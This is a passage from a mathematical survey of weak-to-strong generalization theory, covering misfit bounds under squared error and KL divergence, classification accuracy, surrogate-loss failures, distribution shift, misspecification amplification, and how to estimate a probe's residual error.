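| Medvedev and colleagues | Lies in the leading directions of the student's kernel | Assumed to be zero | The student's error cannot fall below it |
| Oliveira and Paquette | Made of components that the student can eventually learn | As energy not yet learned when training stops | Improvement is limited to a constant factor once it is comparable to the teacher's error |
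| Wu and colleagues | Both models can represent it, in the weak-to-strong theorem | Zero there, but extra noise when learning from true labels | The weak-to-strong theorem no longer applies |
| Zeinalpour and Najafi | Linear in the inputs | Through limited student width, with a similar effect from limited data | The student loses if the residual exceeds the error it filters out |
| *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Correctly labelled inputs have many mislabelled neighbours of the same class | As non-robust inputs and rejected correct labels | The error bound rises, faster for inaccurate teachers |
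| Oh and colleagues | Some network of the student's type makes no errors | Zero for the architecture, but training may not achieve it | Errors persist on inputs with only hard signals |

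## Do the results carry over to classification?

The guarantees so far concern mean squared error. A classifier usually outputs probabilities and learns by minimizing cross-entropy, and people judge it by its accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly. The misfit theorem has a version for cross-entropy, but it needs an unusual training objective, and a residual can weaken the guarantee more than it does for squared error. There is no such theorem for accuracy, and a student can be less accurate than its teacher even when some linear rule labels every input correctly.

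### The misfit theorem for cross-entropy

Let f, g and s now be the probabilities of "yes" according to the target, the teacher and the student. The student's cross-entropy is the mean of −f log s − (1 − f) log(1 − s). Subtracting the target's own entropy, which is the same for every model, leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(f‖s) = mean of f log(f/s) + (1 − f) log((1 − f)/(1 − s)).

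The gain in cross-entropy is therefore KL(f‖g) − KL(f‖s).

Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the misfit theorem by treating squared error and KL divergence as two cases of a *Bregman divergence*. Take a strictly convex function ψ and draw its tangent at q. The Bregman divergence D(p, q) is the height of ψ above that tangent at p. With ψ(p) = p² it equals (p − q)², and with ψ(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) it is the KL divergence. Every Bregman divergence obeys a version of the Pythagorean inequality. Suppose that the set C of possible students is convex and contains the target, and that the student minimizes KL(s‖g). Then

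KL(f‖s) ≤ KL(f‖g) − KL(s‖g),

so the gain is again at least the misfit, which is now KL(s‖g).

The order of the arguments matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. Ordinary cross-entropy training minimizes KL(g‖s), with the teacher g first, but the theorem requires KL(s‖g), with the student s first.

Convexity is also harder to satisfy than in regression. A logistic head applies the sigmoid function to a weighted sum, and the average of two logistic heads is generally not a logistic head. For example, averaging a curve that rises at −5 with one that rises at +5 gives a curve with two steps. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k logistic heads on the same features. For two classes, this adds an error term of order 1/√k to the inequality, as long as the predicted probabilities are not too close to 0 or 1. For c classes, the term is of order √(c/k).

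They mostly used k = 100. When they increased k from 1 to 100, the difference between misfit and gain shrank on every dataset except ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but beyond a certain k it shrank very little. A remaining residual would explain why it levelled off, since both of their theorems assume the target is realizable.

For a yes-or-no concept, that assumption can never hold exactly. The target is always 0 or 1, and a sigmoid with finite weights reaches neither. Larger weights bring its output closer, but they also make the predictions more confident.

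### Confident predictions can magnify a residual

The *log-odds* of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). Write ℓ_s and ℓ_g for the log-odds of the student and the teacher, and M for the misfit KL(s‖g). The generalized law of cosines, an identity for Bregman divergences that Mulgund and Pabbaraju also quote, gives

G = M + ⟨f − s, ℓ_s − ℓ_g⟩.

For targets outside C, the argument behind the sharper squared-error inequality carries over. Let b be the member of C closest to the target in squared error, so that ε = ‖f − b‖² is the squared error in probabilities. With b in place of f, the inner product cannot be negative, because moving from s towards b cannot reduce the divergence from the teacher. The rest, ⟨f − b, ℓ_s − ℓ_g⟩, is at least −√ε‖ℓ_s − ℓ_g‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Hence

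G ≥ M − √ε × (root-mean-square difference between the student's and teacher's log-odds).

The squared-error penalty, 2√(εM), has the same form but uses the difference in outputs instead of the difference in log-odds. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, but log-odds have no upper limit. Log-odds are 4.6 for a probability of 0.99 and 9.2 for 0.9999.

As an extreme example, suppose that the true answer is "yes" for 1% of inputs and that the student's features carry no information, so the student must give every input the same probability. The best constant is 0.01, and ε is 0.0099. The teacher always answers correctly, but its confidence varies.

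| Teacher's probability for the correct answer | Student's loss relative to teacher, reversed objective | Same, ordinary cross-entropy training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| 0.9999 | 0.090 | 0.056 |
| 0.99999999 | 0.181 | 0.056 |

Under the reversed objective, the student averages the teacher's log-odds. If the teacher is very confident, the student gives "yes" almost no probability, so the loss is large on the 1% of inputs where "yes" is correct. The loss grows without limit as the teacher becomes more confident, and in every row it equals the largest loss the bound allows. In ordinary training, the student averages probabilities instead, so its probability of "yes" ends up near 0.01. Under squared error, the loss could not exceed ε.

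Ordinary training has a guarantee of its own, but for a different error. Suppose the student is a single logistic head with unlimited weights. At the optimum, g − s is uncorrelated with every linear function of the features. Applying the law of cosines with the arguments in the other order gives

KL(g‖f) − KL(s‖f) = KL(g‖s) − ⟨g − s, ρ⟩,

where ρ is the part of the target's log-odds that no linear head can reproduce. This version does not need a mixture of heads. However, both errors on the left have the target in second place, which makes them infinite when the target is exactly 0 or 1. The identity is useful only for targets that are themselves uncertain, such as the share of people who prefer one answer to another.

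### Other bounds without realizability

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a KL theorem for targets outside the student's class, but the theorem applies to regression, not classification. The paper normalizes each model's positive outputs across all inputs into a single probability distribution over inputs, and compares two models by the KL divergence between their distributions.

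The inequality printed in their Theorem 4 contains the misfit and two sampling terms but no term for the residual. The remark below it mentions a term of order √ε, and the last line of the proof includes one, so its omission from the printed inequality appears to be a mistake. A term like this is necessary because a student that cannot match a perfect teacher has a positive misfit and a negative gain. The coefficient of √ε in the proof contains 1/γ, where γ is the smallest output that any model may give, so here too outputs near zero magnify the effect of the residual.

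The sampling terms shrink like n^(−½), faster than the n^(−¼) in the corresponding theorem for squared error, but this improvement is doubtful. The proof bounds the integral of a log-ratio and then uses the same bound for the integral of its absolute value, which could be larger because positive and negative parts can cancel in the first integral. Without that step, the argument gives n^(−¼) again.

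Yao and colleagues ran synthetic experiments modelled on those of Charikar and colleagues, and found that the gain was close to the misfit for both directions of KL divergence, even when the student could not represent the target exactly. In the version that used noisy copies of the true network, the noise had a standard deviation of 3 for the teacher and 0.1 for the student, so the residual was probably tiny compared with the teacher's error.

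They also prove a result for classification that assumes neither convexity nor realizability. The student's and teacher's KL errors differ by at most C√KL(g‖s), where C = (√2/γ) log(1/γ) and γ is now the smallest predicted probability. This limits both gains and losses, but with γ = 0.01, C is about 650, and the bound is vacuous unless the misfit KL(g‖s) is below 0.00005.

Xu and colleagues replace convexity with an average over random teachers and students. For a given trained student, they consider all the teachers that could have produced it, for example after training on different samples, and average those teachers' log-odds. They call the result the posterior mean teacher. Their theorem states that the average gain is at least the average misfit minus the product of two quantities:

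- the student's root-mean-square error in probabilities;
- the root-mean-square distance, in log-odds, between the student and its posterior mean teacher.

The penalty is zero if the student matches the average teacher, which happens when it discards only what varies randomly from one teacher to another. The theorem does not assume realizability, but a residual can still matter, because the student cannot match the average if every possible teacher has learned something that the student's features cannot express. If there is only one possible teacher, the average is that teacher, and the penalty is at least the log-odds penalty derived above, because no student in C has a squared error below ε.

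For squared error, Xu and colleagues give an example in which the penalty does vanish. A very wide ridge student is trained by teachers with random weights, on fewer labelled inputs than each teacher has weights. The misfit stays positive while the penalty tends to zero. However, the example limits the length of the teachers' average weight vector while the random part of their weights grows with the dimension, so almost everything the student discards is noise.

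They also infer from their bound that confident students are more likely to outperform their teachers. This would follow if the other terms of the bound stayed fixed, but those terms also change with confidence. In the table above, the students with the most extreme log-odds lost the most.

In practice, the reversed objective helps on some tasks but not others. Xu and colleagues compared ordinary cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy, which is KL(s‖g) plus the student's entropy, on six pairs of language models. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, reverse cross-entropy raised accuracy for all six pairs, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. On CAI-Harmless, a dataset about harmless answers, it lowered accuracy for five of the six.

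### Accuracy and squared error can move in opposite directions

Let x be uniform on [−1, 1], and let the target be +1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. The student fits a linear head to its only feature, x, by minimizing squared error. Any head with a positive weight classifies every input correctly. But even the best head, 1.5x, approximates the values +1 and −1 poorly, with an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the target's variance.

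Suppose the teacher flips 5% of the labels at random. Each mistake is off by 2, so the teacher's mean squared error is 0.20. The student learns 1.35x, which has a mean squared error of 0.2575. The student's error is therefore about 0.06 higher than the teacher's, even though its accuracy is 100% and the teacher's is 95%. For a flip rate q below one half, the gain in squared error is 4q − 3q² − 0.25, which is positive only if q exceeds about 6.6%, while the gain in accuracy is always q.

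This student easily removes random mistakes. If the head has an intercept and the teacher instead mislabels every x between 0 and 0.1, also 5% of inputs, the student learns 1.485x − 0.1. This changes sign at about 0.067, so the student repeats two thirds of the teacher's mistakes and has an accuracy of 96.6%. The gain in squared error is again about −0.06, so it does not distinguish a student that corrects every mistake from one that corrects a third of them.

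Exceptions to a linear rule can cancel a student's improvement in accuracy over its teacher. Suppose a concept follows a linear rule except on 3% of inputs. The teacher labels those exceptions correctly but is wrong on a different 3%. A student that learns the rule corrects the teacher's errors but mislabels the exceptions. Both models are 97% accurate, although they disagree on 6% of inputs.

With two possible labels, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. Therefore

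gain in accuracy = disagreement − 2 × (share of inputs where the student replaces a correct label with a wrong one).

If the student learns a rule with error rate η, the share in brackets is at most η, and the gain is at least the disagreement minus 2η. In the example, this lower bound is 6% − 6% = 0. If the teacher had been wrong on the exceptions too, the student would have corrected 3% of the labels and introduced no new errors.

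This calculation assumes that the student learns the rule. A student that imitates the teacher as closely as possible may not learn it, even if the rule has no exceptions. Suppose the concept is "x is positive" and the inputs just above zero are divided into five neighbouring bands, each containing 1% of all inputs. The teacher is right on the two bands nearest zero, wrong on the next three, and right everywhere else. The correct threshold disagrees with the teacher on 3% of inputs. A threshold above all five bands disagrees on only 2%, so a student that minimizes disagreement chooses it. The student is then wrong on 5% of inputs, compared with 3% for the teacher.

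The projection argument fails here because the set of threshold rules is not convex. The gain is negative even though the misfit is positive and the student could represent the concept exactly.

Real students can also end up less accurate than their teachers. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on 4,000 examples labelled by the smallest GPT-2 model, which was 90.95% accurate. With more passes through the data, the student's accuracy fell below the teacher's. They attribute the drop to overfitting, so it is not evidence of a residual.

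### When training misses a good linear classifier

Finding the linear rule with the fewest disagreements is computationally hard in general, so training minimizes a convex loss such as squared error or logistic loss. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) proved in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* that this substitution can fail almost completely. For any convex loss and any ν above zero, there are data on which some linear classifier has an error rate of at most ν, but minimizing the loss gives an error rate arbitrarily close to 100%.

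Their construction needs only one feature. Here it is with ν = 1%:

| x | Share of inputs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.5% | +1 |
| −0.01 | 49.5% | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5% | −1 |
| −1 | 0.5% | +1 |

The rule "positive if x is positive" matches 99% of the labels. The other 1% of points lie a hundred times farther from zero, so the mean of x times the label is 0.0099 − 0.0100 = −0.0001. Because this mean is negative, minimizing either squared error or logistic loss gives x a negative weight, and the resulting classifier matches only 1% of the labels.

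The labels used to train the student can be interpreted in two ways. If they are all correct, the concept differs from the linear rule on 1% of inputs, and a perfect teacher produces a student that is 1% accurate. If the linear rule is the concept, the teacher is 99% accurate, with errors only on the extreme inputs, and produces a student that is always wrong.

A margin bounds the error rate. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1, and some linear rule classifies all but a share ν of them correctly and at a distance of at least 1/B from its boundary. Ben-David and colleagues show that minimizing the hinge loss, which penalizes wrong answers and correct ones too close to the boundary, then gives an error rate below (B + 1)ν. No convex loss can guarantee an error rate below (B + 1)ν/2 or ½, whichever is smaller. With ν = 1% and a distance of 0.1, the hinge loss guarantees at most 11% errors,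 and no convex loss can guarantee fewer than 5.5%. For squared error, the worst case grows with B² instead of B. These error rates are measured against the training labels. If the concept is linear with this margin and the teacher is wrong on 1% of inputs, the guarantee still allows the student to make several times as many errors as its teacher.

The failures so far involve mistakes on particular inputs, but random mistakes can be just as harmful. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, consider smooth convex losses that never increase, and approach zero, as a prediction becomes more confidently correct. These include logistic loss but not squared error. For every such loss and every flip rate between 0 and ½, they construct four examples, each with two features, that some linear rule classifies perfectly. Minimizing the loss on randomly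 flipped labels still gives a rule that misclassifies two of the four.

The examples are (1, 0), (γ, 5γ) and two copies of (γ, −γ), all with the label "yes", so the sign of the first feature classifies them all correctly. With γ = 0.05 and 10% of labels flipped, minimizing logistic loss gives weights of about 2.9 and 3.5, and both copies of (γ, −γ) are classified as "no". Because of the flipped labels, being very confident about (1, 0) increases the loss, which limits the first weight. Fitting (γ, 5γ) raises the second weight above the first. An intercept would fix the errors on this dataset, but not if we added a mirror image of each example with the label "no".

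On average, cross-entropy treats a "yes" label that flips 10% of the time exactly like a label of 0.9. A teacher that supplies probabilities and is always right, but only 90% confident, would therefore produce the same student as a teacher whose labels flip 10% of the time. That student is right on half of the examples.

Under squared error, by contrast, random flips multiply every input's average label by the same factor, so with unlimited data they shrink the weights without changing any classification, as in the example with 1.35x. But even with perfect labels, the linear head that minimizes squared error on these four points misclassifies both copies of (γ, −γ) for any γ below 1/12.

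Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) argue in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* that the restriction to linear classifiers, not the convex loss, causes the negative result. If they are right, a student with richer features could avoid the failure, but it might also copy more of its teacher's mistakes.

Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020) show in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* that a milder failure occurs even when the inputs are Gaussian. Let opt be the lowest error rate of any linear rule through the origin, measured on the given labels. They flip the labels of points far from the origin so that minimizing any convex, monotone loss gives an error rate of at least order opt × √log(1/opt). The factor √log(1/opt) is about 2 when opt is 1% and 3 when opt is 0.01%. For inputs with heavier tails, the error can be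 of order opt × log(1/opt) or worse. A non-convex loss that approximates the number of mistakes keeps the error within a constant multiple of opt.

Suppose the best rule is the concept and the flipped labels are the teacher's mistakes. The teacher's error rate is then opt, and the student's error rate is at least the rate at which it disagrees with the labels, minus opt. As opt falls, the ratio of that disagreement rate to opt grows without limit. So under this pattern of mistakes, a sufficiently accurate teacher produces a student that is less accurate than the teacher, even though the concept is exactly a linear rule.

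A linear classifier can be accurate even when ε is large. With the linear rule as the concept, ε is 0.96 in the one-feature construction and 0.60 in the four-point example with γ = 0.05. A small ε does help ensure accuracy when the student fits an unrestricted linear head by squared error. If the target is ±1, an output with the wrong sign is off by at least 1, so the student's error rate is at most its mean squared error, ‖Pe‖² + ε.

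Proving this way that the student is more accurate than its teacher requires a large reduction in squared error. A teacher that gives labels of ±1 and is wrong on 5% of inputs has a squared error of 0.20, and the student's must be below 0.05. With ε = 0.01, the student must keep less than a fifth of the teacher's squared error. The student that learned 1.35x classified every input correctly and kept only 0.0075 of the teacher's 0.20, but the proof doesn't apply to it because its ε of 0.25 is too large.

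## Can the residual grow when the inputs change?

Yes, because ε is the residual's mean square over the training inputs, and a student may be used on different ones. Suppose 1% of the training questions are hard, and let h be 1 on hard questions and 0 on easy ones. The target is x₁ + h·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are random signs, and the student's only feature is x₁. The residual is h·x₂, which has size 1 on hard questions and 0 on easy ones, so ε is 0.01. If half of the new questions are hard, the residual's mean square rises to 0.5.

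Let C be the largest ratio of an input's new frequency to its old one. The mean square of any function over the new inputs is at most C times its mean square over the old ones. Here C is 0.5/0.01 = 50, and 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, so the bound is exact. If some new inputs never occurred in training, C is infinite and a small ε does not limit the residual on the new inputs.

The same factor C limits the student's whole error, but the gain also depends on how the teacher's error changes. The table compares two teachers that both add a stray 0.2x₃ term to their labels. The informed teacher includes h·x₂, while the uninformed one omits it.

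| Teacher | Share of hard questions | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 1% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Informed | 50% | 0.04 | 0.50 | −0.46 |
| Uninformed | 1% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Uninformed | 50% | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

A weak teacher probably resembles the uninformed one on hard questions. The student keeps its small advantage over the teacher, but both models are now nearly useless on half of the questions. A positive gain is therefore weak evidence that the student is still useful after the inputs change.

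### Why the projection argument fails

In that example, the formula G = ‖Qe‖² − ε still holds on the new questions because x₁ remains uncorrelated with everything the student drops. The formula does not hold in general, because the proof relies on the student being the head closest to the teacher, and training makes it the closest only on the old inputs.

The gain can then turn negative even if the target is exactly linear on all inputs. Suppose the only feature, x, is ±1 on easy inputs and ±3 on hard ones, and the target is x. In training, 90% of inputs are easy. The teacher is right on the hard inputs but outputs 1.2x on the easy ones, and the student learns 1.1x.

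| Inputs | Teacher's error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% hard (training) | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 50% hard | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.050 | −0.030 |
| 100% hard | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | −0.090 |

The residual is zero in every row, and the head with weight 1 fits the concept exactly. On the training inputs, the difference between teacher and student is uncorrelated with x, because the +0.1 on easy inputs cancels the −0.3 on the rarer hard ones. When hard inputs become more common, the two no longer cancel. If half of the inputs are hard, the last term in the identity G = M + 2⟨g − s, s − f⟩ falls from zero to −0.08. The misfit M is only 0.05, so G is negative.

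On the new inputs, training can increase the mean square of a function, which violates Li and Cai's condition. When half of the inputs are hard, a teacher with an error of 0.020 produces a student with an error of 0.050.

Unlabelled examples of the new inputs are enough to repair this. If the same teacher labels a half-hard sample and the student trains on it, the student learns 1.02x. Its error is 0.002, and the gain again equals the misfit, 0.018. This restores the guarantee but does not shrink a residual, and it requires knowing the new inputs in advance.

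A small ε can also come from a cue that happens to accompany the concept in the training data. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) tests whether linear concept directions depend on such cues by making the environment highly predictive of the label in training, then weakening, removing or reversing the correlation. Suppose the student's only feature is a cue that equals the label, ±1, on 99% of training inputs. Trained on correct labels, the student learns 0.98 times the cue, with an error of about 0.04. If the cue is wrong on 99% of new inputs, the student's error is 3.88, close to the limit of 99 × 0.04. The best head on the new inputs reverses the sign of the weight and has an error of 0.04.

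### When some head is nearly right on every input

The examples so far limit the residual only on average. A stronger assumption is that a single head comes within ε_∞ of the target on every input. Its mean squared error is then at most ε_∞² however the inputs change, but training may not find that head.

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting problem *misspecification amplification*. They study least squares over a finite set F of functions with outputs between −1 and 1. The labels are also bounded, and their average at each input is the target. With n labels and probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new inputs is at most of order

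Cε_∞² + C log(|F|/δ)/n.

More data removes the second term but not the first. The paper also proves that least squares cannot avoid the factor C in general. Whenever √C × ε_∞ is at most ½, there is a set of just two functions for which least squares, even with unlimited data, has an error arbitrarily close to Cε_∞².

For instance, one function might be off by 0.05 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 0.0025. A second is exactly right on 99% of the training inputs and off by slightly less than 0.5 on the other 1%. The second has a slightly lower training error, so least squares selects it. If all new inputs come from that 1%, its error is almost 0.25, or nearly a hundred times that of the first function.

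The same problem can arise with a span of linear heads, not just with two isolated functions. Let x be ±1 on 99% of training inputs and ±10 on the rest. The target has the same sign as x, with magnitude 1.05 on the common inputs and 9.95 on the rare ones, so the head with weight 1 is off by 0.05 everywhere. A student trained on perfect labels learns a weight of about 1.022. It is off by only 0.03 on the common inputs but by 0.27 on the rare ones, where its squared error is 30 times that of the head with weight 1.

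Amortila and colleagues propose an algorithm, *disagreement-based regression*, that avoids the factor C without any information about the new inputs. It compares each candidate function with every rival, counting only the inputs on which the two differ by at least a threshold τ. It then chooses the candidate whose squared error exceeds its rival's by the least in its worst comparison. With τ = 3ε_∞, the error on new inputs is at most

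17ε_∞² + a constant × C log(|F|/δ)/n.

In the two-function example, the algorithm now ignores the small differences on 99% of the inputs, so it rejects the function that is badly wrong on the other 1%. The guaranteed error is 0.0425 instead of nearly 0.25. An extension of the algorithm chooses τ from the data when ε_∞ is unknown.

This is not yet a practical fix for weak-to-strong training. Amortila and colleagues say that the algorithm does not appear to be computationally tractable, and it requires the limit to hold on every input. They show that if only the average error on training inputs is limited, as with ε, no method restricted to the given functions can avoid amplification in general. In the first example, no weight on x₁ can supply the missing h·x₂.

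A teacher's labels are not correct on average. If the algorithm trains on them, it approximates the teacher, and ε_∞ measures how closely a head can match the teacher on every input. The student would then stay close to its teacher on new inputs, which limits how much worse than the teacher it can be but gives no reason to expect it to do better.

### Amplification in sequential decisions

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, prove a bound for linear heads that does allow for wrong labels. Suppose that some head on d features is within ε_∞ of the target everywhere, and that each label is off by at most β. For a suitable choice and weighting of training inputs, the least-squares head is off by at most

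ε_∞ + (ε_∞ + β)√(2d)

on any input. This applies directly to a student trained once, with β as the teacher's largest error. The required inputs are special, however. They keep every input's *leverage*, which measures how unusual its features are compared with those in training, at or below 2d.

For other training inputs, their proof gives the same bound with 2d replaced by the largest leverage, which anyone can calculate from the features without labels. In the example with x = ±10, the rare inputs have a leverage of about 50, which gives a bound of 0.40. The actual error is 0.27.

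The factor √d is more serious when a learner must find the best action. Lattimore and colleagues consider k actions whose values are within ε_∞ of a linear function of d features. The learner tests actions one at a time to find one whose value is within δ of the best.

- For any δ above ε_∞, some feature sets with enough actions require at least ½ exp((d − 1)ε_∞²/(8δ²)) tests on average.
- If δ exceeds 2ε_∞(1 + √(2d)), then 4d log log d + 16 tests are enough for any features, however many actions there are.

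With 1,000 features, getting within 2ε_∞ of the best can take more than 10¹³ tests, while about 7,700 are enough to get within 92ε_∞. When the learner collects noisy rewards over n rounds, the algorithm's total loss is at most of order √(dn log(nk)) + ε_∞n√d log n. The second term grows in proportion to n, up to a logarithmic factor, so learning for longer does not remove the effect of misspecification.

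These results build on Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*. They consider an agent that makes H decisions in a row, each between two actions, for a total reward between 0 and 1. For every policy, a linear function of d features predicts the future reward of each action to within δ in every state. Du and colleagues prove that there are still problems in which finding a policy within ½ of the best, with probability 0.9, takes a number of attempts at least of the order of the smallest of

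- the number of states,
- 2^H,
- exp(dδ²/16).

In the construction, the decisions form a binary tree, and only one final state carries a reward. The states' feature vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the rewarded state's vector, used as a head, is almost right everywhere. But the agent doesn't know which vector that is, so it has to search. The number of attempts it needs is exponential in the number of decisions H once δ is of order √(H/d), where d is the number of features. Ignoring constants, this threshold is only 0.05 for 25 decisions and 10,000 features.

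The exponential results do not apply to a student trained once on fixed labels, because it doesn't search for rewards. Du and colleagues note that a polynomial number of samples is enough if the data distribution is fixed. Lattimore and colleagues make the same distinction. With correct labels and test inputs from the training distribution, the mean squared error is of order d/n + ε_∞², so the misspecification term is not multiplied by d. The sequential case becomes relevant if another system searches for inputs that the student scores highly, since the search changes the inputs.

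### Experiments with shifted inputs

Most recent weak-to-strong experiments study a different shift, between the teacher's training data and the student's. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, on ordinary ImageNet photos and used it to label corrupted ones. They then trained the student, a larger vision model named DINO, on these labels and tested it on photos with the same corruption. The student was less accurate than its teacher for 11 of 19 types of corruption.

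They used the same two models on three datasets with natural shifts: wildlife photos from new camera locations, tissue images from new hospitals and satellite images from different years. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs. The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels.

| Dataset | Teacher | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
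| Wildlife | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

The ceilings for wildlife and tissue show that the student's features were good enough for the new inputs. The poor results there came from the teacher's labels, not from a large residual. The students were also trained and tested on the same kind of input, so these experiments don't test what happens when a trained student is applied to a different kind.

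The effect of a shift was less uniform on text. On Amazon reviews, a Llama student recovered 11% of the performance gap with a shift and 31% without one. When the shift was from judging helpfulness to judging harmlessness, a Qwen student recovered 22%, compared with 23% without a shift, but it had three times as much fine-tuning data in the shifted case. Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, learns how much weight to give each of several teachers. With three teachers, it raised the average share of the gap recovered on the shifted image datasets from 1.8% to 16.1%.

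Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, vary three sets of inputs separately: the teacher's training data, the student's training data and the test data. Each contains a minority group, such as cows photographed away from pastures, with shares a, b and c respectively. Both models can represent the target exactly, so ε is zero and the teacher's errors come from label noise. If the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of inputs, the errors are proportional to

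teacher: p + m(c − a)²,

student: 1 + m(b − a)²,

where p is the number of dimensions in the teacher's group representation, including a constant, and m measures how far apart the groups are. Suppose p is 2, m is 20, the teacher's data has a minority share of 0.4 and the test data 0.5. The teacher's error is then 2.2 units. The student's is 1.0 if its own data also has a share of 0.4, but 2.8 if the share is 0.1. In the second case the student does worse than its teacher even with unlimited teacher-labelled inputs, and without any residual.

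Their experiments on four image datasets fit this pattern. When the teacher was trained on balanced data, students gained more as their own data became more balanced. When the teacher's training data had few or no minority examples, students gained on average if their own data had the same imbalance, but gained less if their data was more balanced. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss more tolerant of wrong labels, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

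The most detailed evidence on training with easy questions and testing on hard ones comes from experiments with correct labels, which rule out teacher error. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels, using the answers of thousands of language models. They then fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time. Improvements were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank with distance, and accuracy sometimes fell below what it was before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest level did well on nearby levels, but its performance deteriorated quickly from the middle levels upwards.

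Earlier results were more encouraging. Hase and colleagues, for example, found that models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. Kordi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the earlier studies' use of human difficulty ratings, which correlate weakly with how hard questions are for models, and to their coarser divisions between easy and hard. The training method may also matter, since Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy problems improved performance on harder ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, although accuracy still fell as the problems became more complex.

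## Can a probe's accuracy reveal the size of the residual?

A probe's accuracy alone cannot reveal the size of the residual, ε. A probe is a linear head fitted to clean labels, so its error on new examples puts an upper bound on ε. But label noise and limited training data also add to that error, and the total does not show how much each contributes. The percentage of correct answers is even less informative, because a probe can classify every input correctly when ε is large.

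Mistaking noise in the probe's labels for the residual can hide a guaranteed gain. The residual affects a student that learns only from its teacher, but the label noise does not. Suppose the misfit M is 0.2. If ε is 0.01, the bound M − 2√(εM) guarantees a gain of about 0.11. If a probe shows only that ε is at most 0.10, the bound is negative and guarantees no gain.

### The three parts of a probe's error

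Write a clean label as y = f + z, where the noise z has variance σ² and averages to zero on every input. The target f is the best head Pf plus the residual r. If the fitted probe computes the function ĥ, its error on a new label is

y − ĥ = z + r + (Pf − ĥ).

The noise is uncorrelated with every function of the input, and the residual is uncorrelated with every function in the student's span, which includes the term in brackets. The cross terms therefore average to zero, and

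held-out squared error = σ² + ε + ‖ĥ − Pf‖².

The last term is the *estimation error*, which comes from fitting the probe to a limited sample. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, split labels in the same way and call the first two parts noise and nonlinearity. They also point out that nonlinearity makes the fitted weights vary from sample to sample, even without noise. A residual therefore also adds to the estimation error.

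Corollary 1 of Dong and colleagues gives the average size of these terms for an unpenalized head with d features and n labelled examples. It assumes that the features and the target are jointly Gaussian. Measured against the target, the error is σ²d/(n − d − 1) from noise plus ε(1 + d/(n − d − 1)) from the residual. Measuring against noisy test labels adds another σ², so

expected held-out error = (σ² + ε)(n − 1)/(n − d − 1).

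A probe's accuracy depends on the noise and the residual only through their sum. The table compares two cases with 1,000 features and 5,000 training examples. The last two rows require a second, independent label for each test input.

| Average | Noise 0.09, ε = 0.01 | Noise 0.10, ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on training labels | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Squared error on held-out labels | 0.125 | 0.125 |
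| Half the squared difference between two labels of one input | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| Product of the probe's errors on those two labels | 0.035 | 0.025 |

The factor (n − 1)/(n − d − 1) is 1.25 here, and dividing it out gives the sum, 0.10. With 5,000 test examples, chance variation in that estimate is about 0.002. So the probe gives a precise upper limit on ε, but the true value could be anywhere from zero to 0.10. If the labels contain no noise, as when a program computes the state of a game board, the sum equals ε.

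In this Gaussian model, no analysis of the same data could separate the two cases. A residual that is uncorrelated with the Gaussian features is also independent of them, as noise is, so the features and a single label per input have the same joint distribution in both columns.

Real residuals often have more structure. If the student's features are the random signs x₁ and x₂, residuals of 0.1x₁x₂ and 0.1x₃ both give ε = 0.01. A flexible model can predict 0.1x₁x₂, a nonlinear function of the features, but not 0.1x₃, which depends on information the features lack. The methods below differ in whether they count this missing information as residual or as noise.

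### Labelling the same input twice

Repeated labels separate noise from a residual for both kinds, as in the earlier coin-flip example. The difference between two labels of one input contains only noise. Independent noise cancels in the average product of the probe's errors on the two labels, leaving ε plus the estimation error, which is 0.025 in both columns of the table.

The classical version is the lack-of-fit test that NIST's *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified* describes. NIST is the US standards agency, and the page belongs to its statistics handbook. The test computes two estimates of the noise variance:

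1. The first pools the variation among labels of the same input. It does not depend on the linear model.
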